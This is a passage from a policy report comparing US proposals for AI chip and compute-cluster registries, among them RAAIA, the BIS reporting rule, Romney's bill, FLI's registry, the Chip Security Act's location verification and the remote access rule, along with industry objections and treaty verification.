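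Three trade groups replied that this was too low. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* asked for reports once or twice a year, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) worried about start-ups and warned that BIS might collect so much data that it became less useful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), wanted only annual reports, because companies would have to coordinate their computing, modelling, testing, forecasting and legal teams.

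CAIP supported the quarterly schedule and replied that the costs were minimal compared with those of building large models or running clusters. This is clearly true for the biggest owners. At an assumed $200 an hour, 333 hours a year cost about $67,000, and Pilz and colleagues put the hardware in Colossus at $7 billion. Even if BIS had underestimated the work tenfold, the annual expense would be about 0.01 percent of the hardware's price. At the same price per chip, however, a firm with 100 chips has $3.5 million of hardware, and $67,000 is nearly 2 percent of that. A form for hardware alone should take much less time, since several of the teams on the Chamber's list would not need to work on it.

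The annual reporting that the companies prefer would also make the records less accurate. If an owner's capacity grew as fast as that of the leading systems, it could be 2.5 times the reported figure by the time the next annual report was due. With quarterly reports, it would be about a quarter above the reported figure. CCIA more usefully suggested letting a firm with no new developments confirm that its earlier report still held. In a chip register, this would spare owners who had bought and sold nothing from filing a full report again.

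The companies had the better argument on confidentiality. BIS planned to accept filings by email. SIIA pointed out that sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another gives no protection against an intruder who can read the inbox. The Center for AI Policy agreed that BIS should improve on this and suggested an encrypted file sharing platform. But encrypted filing mainly protects a report on its way to the government. SIIA also cited recent breaches of data held by the government, and asked BIS to use an isolated system, control access strictly and collect as little data as possible. FAISA would have needed all of these protections, because a national register would put the locations of the country's large clusters in one place. All three groups also wanted protection from freedom of information requests, and CCIA and the Chamber asked BIS to guarantee it outright.

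### Private owners

Some people who build powerful computers at home fear that a chip law would eventually make them register their machines, because old server hardware gets cheaper until hobbyists can afford it. They see no reason to tell the government about a home workstation. Some would accept a rule that covered only hardware too powerful to run at home, if the threshold rose as technology improved.

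A minimum holding of 100 chips would satisfy most of them for now. Colossus draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, so 100 such chips would use as much electricity as about 125 homes. A threshold based only on speed is more worrying. Pilz and colleagues cite a figure that AI chips generally improve by a factor of 1.38 a year at 16-bit precision. If home hardware kept pace, a new machine with a tenth of the threshold speed today would have a successor above the threshold in a little over seven years, even if the rule stayed the same.

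The Administrator could eventually raise the threshold but could also lower it, so hobbyists would have to trust future officials. A permanent exemption for small holdings, written into the law, would protect them more reliably. It would also exempt the volunteers in Robins's example, and Congress would have to decide whether that risk was large enough to justify registering people's home computers.

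## Comparison with other registry and chip-tracking proposals

RAAIA was one of several proposals to track AI hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for reports on large clusters, and BIS drafted a rule to collect them. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill covering data centers, chip sellers and cloud companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked BIS for a registry of individual chips. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, deals with the location of exported chips, and a BIS rule of November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that use chips remotely. Researchers have also designed registries to check compliance with international agreements.

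Only the remote access rule is in force. None of these plans has made American owners register their AI chips or report when they sell them to one another.

| Scheme | What it tracks | Who reports | Trigger | Check on accuracy | Purpose | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | High-performance chips and clusters | Owners, perhaps sellers | Ownership and transfers | No known method | Oversight of training, emergency orders | Model bill, never enacted |
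| Order 14110 and BIS rule | Clusters above 10^20 operations per second | US companies and individuals | Acquisition, or plans for the next six months | Follow-up questions | Assessing industry for national defense | Proposal only; Trump revoked the order |
| Romney bill (S. 5616) | Data centers from 10^20 operations per second; foreign customers | Data center owners, chip sellers, cloud providers | Ownership; risky foreign transactions | Fines, but no hardware inspections | Limiting weapons and cyber risks | Expired in January 2025 |
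| FLI registry | Large clusters and each GPU in them | Chipmakers, buyers with large clusters, cloud providers, developers | Large purchases, including resold chips, and changes in hardware | Comparing reports, later checks on the chip | Finding who could train powerful models | Recommendation only |
| Chip Security Act | Exported chips | For the Commerce Department to settle | Failed check or signs of tampering | Pings, audits or certifications | Stopping smuggling | Pending, in talks on the defense bill |
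| Remote access rule | Computing power supplied to Chinese companies | Licence applicants | Use that needs a licence | Licence review | Closing a gap in export controls | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Treaty registries | Chips and data centers | Owners or operators | Possession, sale or relocation | Inspections and other evidence | Verifying agreed limits | Research proposals |

### Large clusters in the United States

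The executive order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its location and computing power. According to a Federal Register notice (2024), BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers of powerful models. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information about industries that support national defense. So the government has already collected, at least once, some of the information CAIP wanted.

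The rule BIS proposed in September 2024 would have made these reports regular. A company would email BIS by a fixed date each quarter if it had acquired a large cluster or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Because companies would have had to disclose their plans, BIS could have learned of a cluster before anyone switched it on, whereas a transfer report normally arrives after the chips have changed hands.

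The draft had gaps as a register, though. The order covered people who possessed a cluster, but the draft regulation applied to acquiring, developing or "coming into possession" of one. Read literally, the draft required no report from an owner with no plans to expand, although the introduction to the notice suggests that BIS meant to include existing clusters. A company that had reported once could stop writing to BIS after seven quarterly statements that nothing new had happened, even if its cluster was still running. An American buyer of a cluster had to report the purchase, but the seller did not, and neither did a foreign buyer without a presence in the United States. A cluster could therefore have left the country without a notice to BIS under this rule. RAAIA's transfer reports would have suited that case better.

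BIS specified more carefully how to measure a cluster. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excluded the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" calculations, in which a chip skips zeros. It also dropped the executive order's requirement that all the machines be in one data center. Two buildings joined by links faster than 300 gigabits per second could therefore have counted as one cluster, which matters if companies divide training runs among several sites.

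President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The order relied on the Defense Production Act to demand the information, so another president could in principle demand it again as long as Congress keeps that power in force. The act also bars officials from publishing what companies submit unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defense. As a new agency, FAISA would have needed a comparable confidentiality guarantee in its own law.

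Romney's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) would have required much less of data center owners than RAAIA. They would have reported only each covered facility's location and its owner's name, so officials could not have told from the reports how many chips a site held. The list would still have been useful, because it would have named most of the sites that could train a regulated model within a month. The bill covered data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a data center would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training above which the bill began to regulate models. In the same time, 1,000 H100s could reach RAAIA's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, so a list that served the same purpose under RAAIA would have been far longer.

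The bill would also have required chip sellers and cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks on foreign customers. They would have recorded customers' names, internet addresses and ultimate owners, and where they would use the product, and reported transactions that might threaten national security. Sellers could have told which chips were covered, because the bill used the definition in the existing export control list. But it treated any company organized under American law as a US person, whoever owned it, so sellers would not have had to check the Chinese-owned firms in California that buy Nvidia's chips.

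Romney's bill had clearer penalties than those commentators describe for RAAIA's hardware provisions. Anyone who failed to comply, including an owner who never reported a data center, would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a vote.

FLI's proposal comes closest to a full register of the kind RAAIA proposed. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a response to the BIS rule, recommended that BIS register every large cluster and the individual GPUs in it. Chipmakers would report large purchases and the buyer's identity. American buyers that already possessed large clusters would report significant purchases, so that BIS could follow resold chips. Cloud providers would list the types and quantities of chips in their data centers, and developers would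 state which hardware they had used for training. An analyst could compare the four accounts, so an owner who wanted to hide a cluster would need other companies to leave it out too.

The proposal took its threshold from the executive order, so it would have registered chips only in clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more. A firm with 20,000 would have fallen below the threshold, though chipmakers' reports of large purchases might have revealed it, depending on what BIS counted as large.

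### Checking the location of exported chips

The Chip Security Act addresses what happens after a chip leaves the country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where exported chips end up. The article, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months.

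The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the customer's site, certifications by American-headquartered companies that they still control their chips, and electronic location checks. It also allows the Secretary of Commerce to approve other methods. The mechanism therefore need not be inside the chip. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one method is enough and that the Commerce Department chooses which.

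The electronic method, ping-based location verification, checks a chip's location by timing a message to it and back. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time. The chip can be no farther away than the signal could travel in half that time. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

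Suppose a company has permission to keep a chip in Singapore, but smugglers have taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore sends the chip a request over fibre, the reply cannot arrive in less than about 26 milliseconds. The smugglers can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, considers delay-based checks harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

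Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building. Under RAAIA, a ping could have cast doubt on a registry entry that gave the wrong state, but it could not have led an official with an emergency order to the right building.

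A ping would have defeated the alleged trick with serial number stickers in the Super Micro case, because a non-working replica cannot sign a message. Smugglers would instead have to extract the secret key and put it in another device near the server, or leave the chip disconnected. But an honest owner may also have chips in storage or behind a firewall, so a missing response is weak evidence of smuggling by itself. The committee's text allows a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before someone must report a failure to BIS.

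CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares the options on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judges pings combined with physical inspections to be the most robust feasible approach. Pings cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows, while inspectors can follow up on leads from pings. CSET expects the cost to be feasible but "non-trivial", and warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

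Inspections help only if the owner cannot prepare for them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise but quotes the bill at length, objects that it calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise visits. The alleged warehouse of replicas in the Super Micro case supports this objection.

Location checks also need something much like a register, because a ping shows roughly where a chip is but not where it is supposed to be. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after several resales. IAPS likewise suggests pairing the checks with a central chip registry. Rehman notes that the committee's version of the bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory. CSET's reasoning also suggests it should be, because without the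 record each exporter would have to track its own chips through later sales.

### Backdoors and feasibility

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that hidden controls in chips would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. Foreign customers might also avoid American chips if they thought the US government could switch them off.

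Supporters can reply that a location check needs only a signed answer to a message. It does not have to let anyone read the owner's data or stop the machine, and the bill's audits and certifications need no new code on the chip. This reply responds well to the charge that the bill requires a kill switch, but it is less complete on security, because attackers can probe software that accepts outside messages, and the bill allows officials to require "enhanced" mechanisms later. The objection applies much more strongly to FLI's plan. Chaudhry wrote that future chips could run on licences that expire or that an authority revokes for unapproved use, which would amount to the kind of remote control Reber opposes.

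The industry also objected on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

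Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November, it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool judges location from server data and communication delays and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is few compared with the millions of chips in use, and a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when it checks on its own customers. CSET would instead have a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

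### The bill in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents it as a way to keep exported chips from the Chinese military, a much narrower aim than RAAIA's. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the federal government would spend about $12 million on it through 2031, if Congress provides the money. This figure does not include exporters' costs.

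The May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require the first security mechanisms. The committee's text gives it a year, as does an amendment from June (House Rules Committee, 2026). Officials would have two years to assess enhanced mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might not be required until four years after enactment.

Supporters then turned to the annual defense bill. In July, Senator Banks's office carried a report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval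 was the last the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders might release the package within days.

The Chip Security Act looks likely to become law, but this is not certain. Nvidia lobbied successfully in 2025 to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defense bill. If the Chip Security Act passes, U.S. law will require tracking of advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad, but not of chips that stay in the United States, which were RAAIA's main focus.

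### Customers who rent chips

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might run ordinary cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but that claim is harder to defend now that Nvidia has built a tool for such tracking. The point about context still holds, because a chip can pass every location check while a customer in another country uses it over the internet.

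BIS addressed this gap with the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) states that companies need licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole that had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. Martin says the rule concerns Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore and reports that Nvidia plans to apply it worldwide.

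A data center can comply only if it knows who its customers are, so the rule covers people whom a register of owners would miss. A Malaysian company that leased its whole cluster to a Chinese developer could need a licence, although a register of owners would show no change, as with Colossus 1. In another respect the rule is much narrower than RAAIA, because an American start-up could rent 10,000 chips in Virginia to train a dangerous model without coming under it. Romney's know-your-customer checks would not have covered the start-up either, since they applied to foreign customers. FLI wanted cloud providers to verify the identity and intended use of large domestic customers too, and its proposal would have shown more about who was training what than any of the other American plans.

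### Registries for international agreements

The chip registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* looks much like a domestic one, but other governments have to be able to believe its records. An American agency can fine or prosecute a company that lies to it, whereas a government that suspects a cluster is hidden in another country has no such power, and the other country's government may have helped to hide it.

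Treaty registries therefore depend more on evidence that the owner does not control. Declared data centers help because inspectors can compare a building's power supply with its declared number of chips. Inspectors would have many buildings to visit, since the paper's possible cut-off of 1 megawatt would cover sites about a hundredth the size of the clusters in the BIS rule. Pings could reduce the number of visits, but only if both sides trusted the landmark servers and the keys inside chips that mostly come from American companies.

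Secrecy is also a harder problem between rival countries than between a company and its own government. The company worries about leaks, but a country that declares its data centers gives their addresses to a possible enemy. The parties could limit the danger by declaring regional totals first and giving exact addresses only to inspectors, though this would make the register slower to check.

Rehman suggests that the Commerce Department's optional record of exported chips could later help verify a treaty. The record would help account for American chips in third countries. But another party to the treaty would also want to count the clusters inside the United States, which would require a domestic register like the one RAAIA proposed.
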